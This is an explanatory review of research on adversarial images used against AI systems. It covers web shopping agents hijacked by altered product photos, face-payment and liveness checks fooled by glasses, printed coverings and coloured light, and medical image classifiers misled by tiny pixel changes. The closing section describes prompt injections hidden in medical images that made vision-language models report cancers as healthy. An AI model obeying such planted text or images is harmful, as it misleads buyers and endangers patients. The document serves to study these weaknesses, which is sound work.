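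The altered watermark made the public model Qwen2.5-VL fail on 97% of the questions it had answered correctly on the clean pages, and another public model, InternVL2.5, fail on 72%. An ordinary watermark made them fail on only 4% and 9%, and random changes inside the letters had about as little effect. In one case, Qwen answered "100,000,000 pounds" when the correct figure was 26,761. Volunteers judged about 98% of the altered pages fully readable.

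The attack could work even with almost all of the watermark in empty parts of the page. Han and colleagues found that it then succeeded on 99% of questions with Qwen, but only 22% with InternVL. They also attacked MinerU2.5, a program that first divides a page into regions and then reads each one. When the researchers supplied the correct regions, it read the altered pages almost normally, which showed that most of its errors came from the first step.

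These results depended on full knowledge of the model. Watermarks made for Qwen caused InternVL to fail on 12% of questions, compared with 9% for an ordinary watermark. Shrinking the page before Qwen read it cut the attack's success rate from 98% to between 17% and 25%. When the researchers designed the watermark to work at several sizes, the rate on shrunken pages rose to between 23% and 41%.

Text also makes transfer attacks on commercial models harder. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models to compute image changes meant to make commercial systems misidentify the person in a news article. Altering only the photo failed on every model, because the models could still read the article. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the question directed their attention to the text.

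Pictures of medicine boxes, which have prominent labels, needed changes of up to 32/255, compared with 8/255 for most photos. Even then, the models' output often included the real name on the box. An attacker relying on transfer would therefore probably find it harder to make a model misread a printed total than misidentify an object.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is a program that looks at web pages for a user, compares products and may place an order. Sellers usually supply their own product photos, so a dishonest seller can upload an altered file without printing anything or interfering with a camera.

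Zhang and colleagues showed six models a $50 watch and a $440 watch, and all six recommended the $440 one. After the researchers altered the photo of the $50 watch to resemble a Rolex in the models' internal representation, all six recommended that watch instead. In another test, they gave ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results for smart watches. They had replaced one product photo with a picture of a toy watch made of candy, altered to resemble an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended it and called it "more premium" than the others. These were individual demonstrations, so they don't provide a general success rate, and the models didn't buy anything.

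*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an altered image could control what a web agent clicks. The attacker controlled one picture on the page, such as a product thumbnail, but could not change the page's code or the user's request. Since a shop may display the product in any position and next to any competing product, the researchers optimised the picture across many rearranged versions of the page, similar to how expectation over transformation averages over camera views.

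The researchers ran 2,250 tasks covering 13 public websites and a test environment, and counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. The average success rate was 91.9%, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. The researchers had full access to the agents' code and the public models the agents used while preparing the images, so the result is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary seller could achieve.

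Telling a shopping agent to buy the cheapest item doesn't necessarily protect the buyer. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, Qian and Kang (2026) gave agents that instruction on 200 simulated shop pages, each with one cheap and one expensive product. They altered the expensive product's photo by up to 8/255 per pixel and left the price text alone. Two agents based on public models chose the expensive product on 82% and 79% of the pages, compared with 4% when the photos were unaltered. Sometimes the agent acknowledged the high price but still called the product better value.

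The attack also transferred to three older commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with success rates between 35% and 41%. In all these tests, the attacker knew the layout of the page in advance, which a seller on a real site might not.

Compressing the images reduced the success rate on the first agent only from 82% to 72%. Verifying the price separately before the agent acted reduced it to 12%, but also lowered the agent's accuracy on unaltered pages from 96% to 88%. Qian and Kang warn that an attacker could respond by also targeting the program that reads the price. The attacker would then have to fool two readers with one page, as with the figures and words on a check.

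## Can face payment and remote identity checks be fooled?

Face payment lets a shopper pay without a card or PIN, and a remote identity check lets a customer open a bank account from home with a selfie and a photo of an identity document. Both rely on software to decide from camera images whether a real person is present and who that person is. Researchers have fooled each of these steps in the laboratory. They have also fooled some complete commercial products, though usually less often.

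### How a face becomes a match

The software first finds the face in the picture, then rotates, crops and resizes it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are always in about the same place. A liveness check then has to rule out photos, screens and masks. Some checks ask the user to blink or turn their head, while others silently look for signs of a fake, such as paper texture or a lack of depth. Many systems also reject faces that are blurred or badly lit.

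The last step is matching. A network turns the cropped face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Training adjusts the network until photos of the same person produce similar lists and photos of different people produce dissimilar ones. The system stores one list when a customer enrols and computes a new one at each later attempt. A common way to compare two lists, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

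similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose each list had only two numbers and the stored one was (3, 4). A new photo that gives (4, 3) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while one that gives (4, −3) has a similarity of 0. The system accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.7 it would accept the first photo and reject the second.

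An attacker can also alter an image to optimise this similarity. They raise its similarity to a victim's photo to impersonate the victim, or lower its similarity to their own photo to avoid being recognised.

As Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, developers derive the threshold from the rate of false acceptances they will tolerate. The right rate depends on the task. Unlocking a phone requires one comparison, with the owner's face. A shop terminal may have to find a customer among many enrolled faces, and every comparison is another chance of error. If one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers produces a false match, and the errors are independent, a face compared with 1,000 strangers has about a 63% chance of matching at least one. Such a terminal therefore needs a much stricter threshold or other information to narrow the search.

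### Measuring the errors

The matcher's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts, and its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Neither rate measures resistance to attacks. A matcher with a very low false match rate may still accept a good mask of a customer because the mask looks like the customer.

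The international standard for testing liveness checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, therefore has separate rates for attacks:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of a given type that the liveness check accepts as real.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of real, honest users that the liveness check rejects as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impersonation attempts that the complete system accepts.

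A stricter liveness check catches more masks but also rejects more genuine customers, which lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER. An APCER therefore means little without the BPCER at the same setting.

An impostor has to pass every stage in the same attempt. If the liveness check accepts 5% of masks of a certain type, and 60% of those masks also match the victim, the complete system accepts about 3%. Testing the matcher alone would give 60%, so it matters a lot whether an experiment included a liveness check.

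It also matters whether the experiment tested impersonation or dodging. Dodging, which means avoiding recognition, doesn't help a thief at a payment terminal because the purchase fails. A thief who impersonates a customer can spend that customer's money or open an account in their name. Dodging is useful where a system looks for people it should refuse. Wang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a gate that opens only if it detects a face and that face is not on a blocklist. A bank might also compare applicants with known fraudsters. Impersonation is usually harder than dodging, because the attacker has to get close to one particular person's list of numbers rather than just move away from their own.

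### Glasses and masks

The best-known early attack on face recognition used patterned glasses. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) computed a colour pattern for the frames, printed it and had people wear the glasses. A wearer could avoid recognition or pass as someone else. The researchers mostly assumed full knowledge of the face-recognition model, but they also showed how similar methods could work without it.

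The pattern had to fool the model after being printed, so the optimisation penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The same team's follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), treated such requirements as additional goals for the attack. According to a comparison in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), neither the frames nor most other early wearable attacks were tested against a commercial liveness check.

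Three years later, staff of the AI company Kneron tested real payment terminals with masks instead of computed patterns. Roberts (2019), in *Airport and Payment Facial Recognition Systems Fooled by Masks and Photos*, reported that they wore high-quality 3D masks of other people in shops in Asia and made purchases through Alipay and WeChat. They also fooled a self-boarding terminal at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport with a photo on a phone screen. Kneron said that the method was unlikely to become widespread because its masks came from specialist makers in Japan, but that thieves might use it against rich or famous people. Kneron was developing its own face recognition at the time, so it had a commercial interest in showing that its rivals' systems were weak. Roberts does not say how many attempts failed.

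A 2021 test showed that patterned glasses can fool face recognition on consumer phones. *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) describes the test, which was run by RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University. The team used a photo of the phone's owner to compute a pattern for the area around the eyes, then printed it and stuck it to a pair of frames. Within 15 minutes, a tester wearing the glasses had unlocked all 19 Android phones. The phones came from five Chinese brands and ranged from cheap models to a flagship released the month before. The glasses did not unlock an iPhone 11. The team also passed the face checks of some government and financial apps, and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

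This is strong evidence that some products on sale at the time were weak, since the attack worked from start to finish on complete devices. The reason it worked is less clear. Kang mentions no comparison with glasses that simply carried a cut-out photo of the owner's eyes, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern contributed. The account also relies on the team's own description of its test.

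Few published studies test complete products. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 papers that used laboratory set-ups and only 4 that tested a complete system in uncontrolled conditions. In a typical laboratory test, a volunteer wears an adversarial object, and a researcher takes a photo and submits it to a model or an online matching service. Such a test can omit the liveness check.

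### Printed coverings that pass as skin

A flat sticker looks wrong in a depth or infrared image even if it fools the face-matching software. Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked at RealAI, therefore 3D-printed adversarial coverings. Their main design covers the eyes and nose and has the shape and colours of a face.

A 3D model of such a covering has tens of thousands of points, each with a position and a colour. When the researchers optimised all of these directly, the surfaces came out jagged and the attack transferred poorly to other matchers. They got better results with a standard statistical model of faces, which describes any face as an average face plus a weighted mix of typical variations. The attack then adjusted only 224 weights: 80 for identity, 64 for expression and 80 for skin colour and texture. Every result looked like a plausible face. In a digital test against one commercial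 matching service, these coverings succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 75% for direct optimisation and 36% for a flat pattern optimised over many transformations.

The physical test used 50 pairs of attackers and victims. On three commercial matching services, the covering raised the attackers' average similarity to their victims from 9–24% to 75–84%. Four commercial liveness services each accepted 41 to 48 of the 50 attackers.

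The team then tested the coverings on two phones and two access-control terminals, all with depth cameras. The coverings fooled one device in 23 of 50 attempts and the other three in 6, 7 and 3 of 10 attempts each. The researchers did not disclose which device was which. On the first device, 33 of the 50 attackers matched their victims but only 23 also passed the liveness check, so the check stopped almost a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

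Part of this success may come from the covering simply looking like the victim, as an ordinary mask would. The optimisation started from the victim's face shape and colours. In a digital test, this roughly doubled the success rate on a commercial service, from about 42% when it started from the attacker's face to 85%. The researchers did not report how well an unoptimised copy of the victim's face would have worked on the devices. The attackers needed a good 3D printer and a photo of the victim, and anyone watching the terminal would probably have noticed the covering.

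### Fooling the liveness check

A printed photo of a customer matches that customer, so an attacker's main obstacle is the liveness check. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, attacked this check by shining coloured light on printed portraits. The right colour made a research liveness model classify the paper as skin, while the face remained clear enough to match.

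The researchers attacked a pipeline of three research models, for liveness, image quality and matching. Under normal light, only 7% of the printed photos fooled the liveness model. With coloured light and the best arrangement of camera and lamp, 96% did, and the researchers reported 88% success against the full pipeline. They found the colours by simulation, using only the model's yes-or-no outputs. Making the search robust enough for real lighting took about 24,000 queries per photo. However, the same few colours worked for many photos, so an attacker could reuse one without a new search. The best shared colour succeeded in 87% of attempts in one arrangement and 42% in another.

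Two commercial liveness products were much harder to fool. They accepted 10.6% and 3.2% of the 500 photos the team took under coloured light. This was partly because the products required the picture to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper. One of them also rejected many pictures for their unusual lighting before they reached the liveness model.

The comparison puts the attack at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers could not query the commercial products enough to search for the best colours and angles, so they used random ones. Even a low success rate can be a problem if the attacker can keep trying. At 3.2% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give about a 48% chance of at least one success. Real attempts with the same photo would not be independent, but the example shows why a limit on failed attempts is useful. Gharib, Burns and Zizi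 (2026) make a similar point in *A-Live* about automated attacks, which can repeat an attempt on a large scale.

Cao and colleagues also surveyed 40 people who said they worked in the industry. 78% of them considered visible attacks more harmful in practice than imperceptible ones, and 98% considered them easier to carry out. The researchers recruited the participants through an online marketplace for small tasks, so this is weak evidence about what banks think. But the answers fit the setting, because nobody is at an unattended terminal to notice a strange light or a patterned pair of glasses.

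The coloured-light attack uses a picture of the victim. An attacker who starts from a picture of someone else has to fool the matcher and the liveness check with the same image, and changes that help with one may not help with the other. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods on both tasks. These methods fooled three research matchers in 21% to 44% of cases, the liveness models in about 2% to 5%, and both together in at most 1.5%.

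The team's own method computes one gradient for the matcher and another for the liveness model. If one loss is much larger, its gradient dominates and the attack makes little progress on the other model. The method therefore adjusts the weight of each loss at every step, according to the attack's progress on each model. It compares the networks' inner layers as well as their final outputs, which makes the attack transfer better to other models.

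On 1,000 pairs of pictures, this attack fooled both models in 53% to 59% of cases with one liveness model and 27% to 29% with another. Without balancing the two losses, the rate with the second liveness model fell by about half, to 14% to 15%. The joint rates were close to the product of the success rates on the separate models, which suggests that combining the two stages gave no protection beyond what each provided on its own.

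Zhou and colleagues made their changes to digital images from research collections. They did not print the results or test a commercial product.

### Phone screens, interference and reflections

*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that most physical attacks on face recognition require equipment, a specially made item or a design tailored to one person. Three studies from 2026 looked for simpler ways to disturb the image, with mixed results.

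In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) displayed an adversarial patch on the screen of a phone held near the user's mouth. They computed the patch on three public face-recognition models and relied on it also working against a commercial face-recognition camera. Five volunteers each tried five patches, five times per patch. The best version stopped the camera from recognising them correctly in 56% of the trials, compared with 24% to 28% for older patches on the same screen. A blank screen or a random pattern did not have this effect, so the failures were not caused simply by covering part of the face.

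The researchers expected a screen to make the attack easier, because it can show abrupt changes of colour that a printer would blur. Yet the version that still favoured smooth patterns reached 56%, compared with 48% for the version without this restriction. With only five volunteers, the difference may be due to chance. The test covered only dodging and did not include the manufacturer's own defences, so it does not show that anyone could use a phone screen to pay with another person's account.

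Electromagnetic interference affects the camera itself. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka placed a wire loop near an unmodified phone and transmitted a radio signal that disturbed the timing of its image sensor. This added coloured vertical stripes to the picture. They showed the phone 50 faces on a laptop screen and compared how well seven face matchers recognised them with and without the interference.

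The effect depended heavily on the matcher. With thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, a commercial matcher's false non-match rate rose from 0% to 22%. The rate for a matcher based on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model from Meta, rose from under 1% to 100%. Two large models trained with ArcFace, a method that pushes different people's lists of numbers further apart, made no errors in either condition. The attack can therefore lock a legitimate user out of some systems, but an attacker cannot use it to impersonate a chosen victim.

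The study also reports that, at a threshold with a 5% false match rate, the interference made an old model, VGG-Face, accept up to 96% of the people as someone else. At such a loose threshold, even a face without interference would have about a 92% chance of matching at least one of 49 other people, if the comparisons were independent. The 96% figure is therefore poor evidence that interference allows impersonation.

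*Ghost Attack* (2026), by the same two researchers, came closer to impersonation. It is based on a theatre illusion called Pepper's ghost. The camera films the attacker through a sheet of glass that also reflects a picture of someone else from a bright screen, so the two faces overlap in the image. Nothing touches the attacker's face, and the attack requires no access to the model.

The highest IAPAR was 32.75% of video frames, against an ArcFace-trained matcher. Most of these frames matched a third person who was neither in front of the camera nor in the reflection. The projected person, whom a thief would want to impersonate, was matched in only 6.7% of frames. Across the five matchers, the highest rate for the projected person was 9.3%. These figures again come from a 5% false match rate, which would let about one stranger in 20 through, far too many for payments. At 1%, the highest rate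 for the projected person fell to 7.3%, and the rate with the ArcFace-trained matcher fell to zero.

A system that examines a whole video and accepts the user after a single matching frame gives an attacker many chances. At the 1% setting, the matcher that accepted 7.3% of frames accepted at least one frame in 27 of the 100 videos. Requiring several matching frames would make such isolated errors less useful to an attacker.

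The experiment shows mainly that the three liveness models could not recognise a screen. The "people" in it were photos on a laptop screen, all of which a liveness check should have rejected, but the models accepted 90% to 95% of frames with no reflection added. With the reflection at full attack strength, they accepted roughly 80% to 95%. The reflection lowered the acceptance rate for two of the models, in one case from 89.75% to 79.5%. The experiment did not include living participants or a structured-light depth sensor, which measures the shape of the face.

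### What depth, secure hardware and a second factor change

A structured-light sensor projects a pattern of infrared dots and calculates the distance to each part of the face from the way the pattern shifts. It measures a photo or a screen as flat, however realistic the picture, which rules out the cheapest presentation attacks. The iPhone X that resisted the masks in 2019 and the iPhone 11 that resisted the glasses in 2021 both have this type of sensor, although neither test showed that the sensor was the reason.

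Depth alone does not expose a person wearing patterned glasses, because the face behind the glasses is real and has a normal shape. It helps more if the matcher also uses the depth or infrared image to identify the person, because a pattern printed in colour then alters only part of the evidence. A depth sensor makes an attack more expensive and less reliable, but the printed coverings, which imitate the shape of a face, still sometimes defeated all four devices with depth cameras.

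Secure hardware can isolate the path from the sensor to the matching software, which makes injection attacks harder, such as the one criminals used in a Chinese tax-invoice fraud. It does not protect against a mask in front of the lens, because the image still comes from the real camera. In a remote identity check, the bank also has to verify that the phone has this protection and that its owner has not disabled it.

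If a payment also requires a second factor, such as a PIN or a registered device, an impostor who defeats the whole face system still needs that factor to pay. The second factor helps less if the same attack can defeat both. A thief who steals a phone and unlocks it with the owner's face may also receive the bank's text messages on it, so a code sent to that phone adds little protection. A PIN that the thief doesn't know would still stop the payment.

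## How easily are diagnostic image models misled?

A diagnostic model usually receives its image as a digital file from a scanner or an archive, so an attacker who can reach that file doesn't need a pattern that survives printing. Hospitals also take most scans from standard positions with standard settings, so an attacker has little variation in angle or lighting to allow for. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019) gave this standardization as one reason medical models might be easier to attack than the vision systems of cars. They also ran an early test that most later work on medical images starts from.

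### The first tests on medical classifiers

The researchers built three classifiers: one to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) in photos of the back of the eye, one to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in close-up photos of skin. All three started from ResNet-50, a widely used network already trained to classify the everyday photos in ImageNet, and were then trained further on public medical images. The well-known medical models that the team imitated had also used this kind of initial training, called pretraining.

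The team attacked the classifiers with adversarial patches and with projected gradient descent, which made changes too small for the researchers to see. For the transfer attacks, they computed the changes on a second, separately trained network of the same design. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got right.

| Images | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
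| Small changes, white-box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small changes, transferred | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial patch, transferred | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The last row is a control. Any patch covers part of the picture, so it can cause errors just by hiding the diseased area. To measure how much the computed pattern added, the researchers pasted in a real image at the same size, choosing the one that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the attack's target class. It caused far fewer errors than the computed patches.

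Accuracy understates the effect of the control, the real-image patch. Medical studies often use another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the real-image patch, the X-ray classifier's AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.539, and the skin classifier's fell to 0.482. The X-ray classifier's accuracy still stayed at 92.1%. This can happen when most of the test images are healthy, because a model that calls nearly everything healthy is then usually right.

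The real-image patches left two of the three classifiers with almost no ability to tell diseased images from healthy ones. The computed patches lowered the AUROC to 0.004 or less, which means that nearly every diseased image scored lower than nearly every healthy one. The researchers added all the patches digitally, so the test doesn't show whether a printed patch would work in front of a medical camera.

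### Are medical images easier to attack than other photos?

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) repeated the white-box attacks on the same three tasks to find the smallest pixel changes that worked. With each pixel allowed to change by at most 1/255, projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to zero on the retina and X-ray images and to 0.4% on the skin images. On the X-rays, a limit of 0.3/255 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0.6%. They compared this with everyday photos, for which attacks often need more than 8/255.

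They suggested two reasons. The first is that biological tissue has a lot of fine texture, which can make a network's output sensitive to large areas of the image unrelated to the disease. The second, which they considered more important, is that the networks are too large for the job. A network designed to distinguish a thousand kinds of object has far more capacity than it needs to tell two diagnoses apart, and the excess can make the loss rise very steeply around each training image. The evidence for both reasons came mainly from plots of individual images.

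The comparison with everyday photos exaggerates the difference. The 8/255 figure comes from targeted attacks, while Ma and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success. With two possible diagnoses there is only one wrong answer, but a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to produce one particular label out of a thousand. Ma and colleagues' X-ray classifier was also weak before any attack, with an AUROC of only 0.61 despite an accuracy of 94.0%.

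The same study found that the altered images were easy to detect. Simple detectors using the network's internal features distinguished them from clean images with an AUROC above 0.98, but the attacks were not designed to avoid detection.

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, disputed the claim that medical systems are easy to attack. An outsider would rarely have a hospital model's weights and would have to rely on transfer, which means building the attack on a different model. In their transfer tests, the changes became visible before they were strong enough to do the most damage. Changes of the same maximum size were almost impossible to see in retina photos and tissue samples but faintly visible in X-rays.

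### What the attacker's model has to share with the target

These researchers then tested how similar the attacker's model has to be to the target. They trained two types of network, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on three tasks: finding diabetic retinopathy in retina photos, finding 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in microscope images. Some of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and others started from random weights. They also split the training images into two halves with no patients in common, so that the attacker's model and the target could be trained on different patients' images.

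Each pixel could change by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 2.5 steps on the usual 255-step scale. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the computed changes among the pixels. This left the AUROC within 0.01 of its original value, so the attack's effect came from the pattern of the changes, not their size.

| Target and attacker's model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
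|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained target, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Target with random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random start, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random start, same design, different patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Both random start, different designs and patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

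The table shows the target's AUROC. In the retina task, the attack lowered it severely when both networks were pretrained, even if their designs differed. When only the target was pretrained, its AUROC stayed at or above 0.80. Attacks probably transfer better between pretrained networks because these networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet and so share weaknesses. Across tasks, pretraining helped attacks transfer most where it had also improved diagnosis most, which supports this explanation. In the lymph node task, pretraining did not improve diagnosis, and attacks between networks of the same design were less effective when both were pretrained than when both started from random weights.

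Attacks transferred less well when the attacker's model was trained on different patients from the target's, but this gave little protection to a pretrained network with few training images of its own. Bortsova and colleagues trained such a network on about 3,900 retina photos, then attacked it with images altered using a model of the same design trained on other patients. The network's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.13. A hospital that adapts a standard pretrained network to a small private collection would be similarly vulnerable.

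These results matter for interpreting the 2019 transfer figures, because Finlayson and colleagues gave their substitute the same design, pretraining and training data as the target. Their attacker therefore knew a great deal for an outsider. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers keep design details private and, where possible, avoid standard components. Avoiding those components can harm patients by making a model worse at diagnosis. Without pretraining, the retina model's AUROC was 0.86 instead of 0.94.

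*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, but it adds less than its size suggests. It tested seven attacks on seven networks with four collections of medical images, and measured both how often the attacks succeeded and how distorted the images looked. Raising the limit on how much each pixel could change sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, increased the success rate of transferred attacks on one family of networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. The paper concludes that the success rate is a poor measure of how large or visible a change is.

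But they had taken the networks straight from ImageNet without training them on any medical images. Such networks would probably get most unaltered scans wrong too, yet they counted every wrong answer after an alteration as a success. They don't report accuracy on unaltered images, so the success rate can't be corrected for this. It may be flat simply because the networks could not do the task. The advice to report visibility alongside success is still sensible, and Bortsova and colleagues had already done so.

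### Convolutional networks and transformers

Most of the networks described so far are convolutional. They slide small filters across the image, so their early layers respond to local details such as edges. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to compare, however far apart they are. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues tested whether this difference affects robustness to attacks on microscope images of tumours in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022).

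Researchers trained a ResNet and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on slides from 249 patients at another hospital. Without an attack, the two models performed about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.960 and 0.958. The researchers then attacked them using projected gradient descent, with three very small limits on how much the images could change. At the largest limit, 0.0015, the ResNet's AUROC fell to 0.429 and the transformer's only to 0.827. In a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, an attack with the same limit reduced the ResNet's AUROC from 0.782 to zero.

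The team found that the transformer had smaller gradients and kept the cancer types further apart in its internal representation, so a small change was less likely to move an image from one type to another. The transformer's advantage did not seem to come from its size or from more pretraining images, since a larger convolutional network with more pretraining was about as vulnerable as the ResNet, and more vulnerable to some attacks. The transformer also had many parameters, which complicates the idea that oversized networks are the main problem.

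Based on these results, the researchers recommended transformers for pathology and described them as orders of magnitude more robust. That difference holds only for tiny changes. At a budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent attacks succeeded on 64% of image tiles with the ResNet and 61% with the transformer. The one doctor who judged a few altered tiles began to notice the noise at about 0.13 for the transformer, so an attack at 0.1 could still go unseen. The researchers do not report results between 0.0015 and 0.1, the range most useful to an attacker.

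Changes within the smallest budgets may be lost when the image is saved in a normal file. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0015 is about 0.4 of a step on the 255-step scale, so saving the image with 8 bits per colour would round most such changes away. The same applies to the budget of 0.3/255 in the X-ray test by Ma and colleagues.

### One noise pattern for many pathology models

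Newer pathology systems often start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from millions of tissue images. A developer leaves this network unchanged and trains a small classifier on its output. Many products could therefore depend on the same few foundation models, and a weakness in one could affect all the products built on it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, looked for a single noise pattern that would work on any tissue image. They adjusted the pattern to make the foundation model's output for an altered image as different as possible from its output for the original, measured by cosine similarity, without aiming for a particular wrong diagnosis. To stop the pattern from depending too much on one model, they randomly hid parts of it and switched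 off some of the model's connections during the search. Computing a pattern took about 13 minutes with 900 images.

A single pattern, computed on the public model UNI2-h, was added to images of nine types of tissue from patients whose slides were not used to compute it. It reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on UNI2-h from 97.4% to 12.3%, when guessing among nine types would give about 11%. The same pattern also reduced accuracy with two models it was not made for, from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath. Random noise with the same maximum strength had almost no effect.

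All seven foundation models in the main test were vision transformers, so using a vision transformer doesn't guarantee safety. The result is compatible with the 2022 comparison because this test's budget was much larger. Each pixel could change by up to 20 steps out of 255, about 50 times the largest of the three small budgets in the kidney cancer test. The pattern also transferred to convolutional networks, cutting the accuracy of one from 92.8% to 46.9% on a separate collection of images.

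The universal pattern is somewhat less effective than a pattern computed for a single image, but it can be reused on different images. Patterns computed separately for each image reduced accuracy on those images to zero, but accuracy was still 95.0% when the researchers added the same patterns to other images. An attacker who can tamper with a scanner's output but doesn't know which patient comes next would need a universal pattern.

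Misreading small image tiles does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis for a whole slide, which combines information from many tiles. The slide-reading assistant SlideChat answered 54.2% of diagnostic questions correctly, but 49.1% when the images included a pattern designed to mislead its image encoder. Accuracy fell more on some questions, including from 79.3% to 60.6% on whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of treatment. The researchers emphasise that the damage carries over to whole slides, but the overall drop of five percentage points is far smaller than the drop on single tiles.

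Some medical models outline an organ or a tumour instead of naming a disease, a task called segmentation. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attacks on segmentation models succeeded, but they tested only classification themselves. Wang and colleagues say their pattern still needs testing on segmentation and cell counting.

None of these experiments attacked a product in use at a hospital. In the nearest evidence, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices*, Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed documents and known security flaws for 15 FDA-authorised devices, including software that looks for breast cancer and diabetic retinopathy. They judged that an attacker could feed false data into 11 of the devices, often through connected equipment such as a retina camera whose computer ran Windows 7. This suggests that attackers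 could get an altered image to some authorised models, but it does not show how often those models would then give a wrong answer.

### Instructions hidden in images

Multimodal models can read text in a picture, which allows a simpler kind of attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker adds text that the model treats as an instruction or as a fact. The attacker doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of the model's weights.

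Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested whether inserted instructions could mislead four commercial models from 2024. They used images from 18 cancer patients, including scans, skin photos, endoscopy pictures and microscope slides. They asked the models to describe each image, then added an instruction to describe the organ but say that it looked healthy. The instruction appeared in the typed request, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it.

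The models missed between 17% and 41% of the cancers without the added instruction, and between 57% and 92% with it. GPT-4o's miss rate rose the most, from 22% to 89%. Text placed in the preceding image generally did less harm than text in the other two positions.

Some of the instructions were hard for a person to notice because the letters were tiny or almost the same colour as the background. These worked about as well as large, clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of the cancers when the text was conspicuous but only 14% when it had low contrast. That is less than the 35% it missed with no instruction, so it may have failed to read the faint letters. If so, newer models that read faint text better could be more vulnerable to hidden instructions unless they are also trained to ignore them.

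The models also performed poorly without any attack. Every image showed a cancer that looked highly suspicious to the researchers, yet even the best model missed about one in six. Because the set included no healthy patients, the researchers could not test whether an instruction can make a model report a disease that isn't there.

Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested both kinds of error on 100 short video clips from operations and endoscopies. They asked four models questions such as whether a needle, a polyp or bleeding was visible, then laid false text over the picture. When the text stayed on screen for the whole clip, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, fell from 80% to 50%. OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% and the public model Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 16%. Text that appeared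 only briefly had a smaller effect, lowering Gemini's accuracy to between 71% and 73%.

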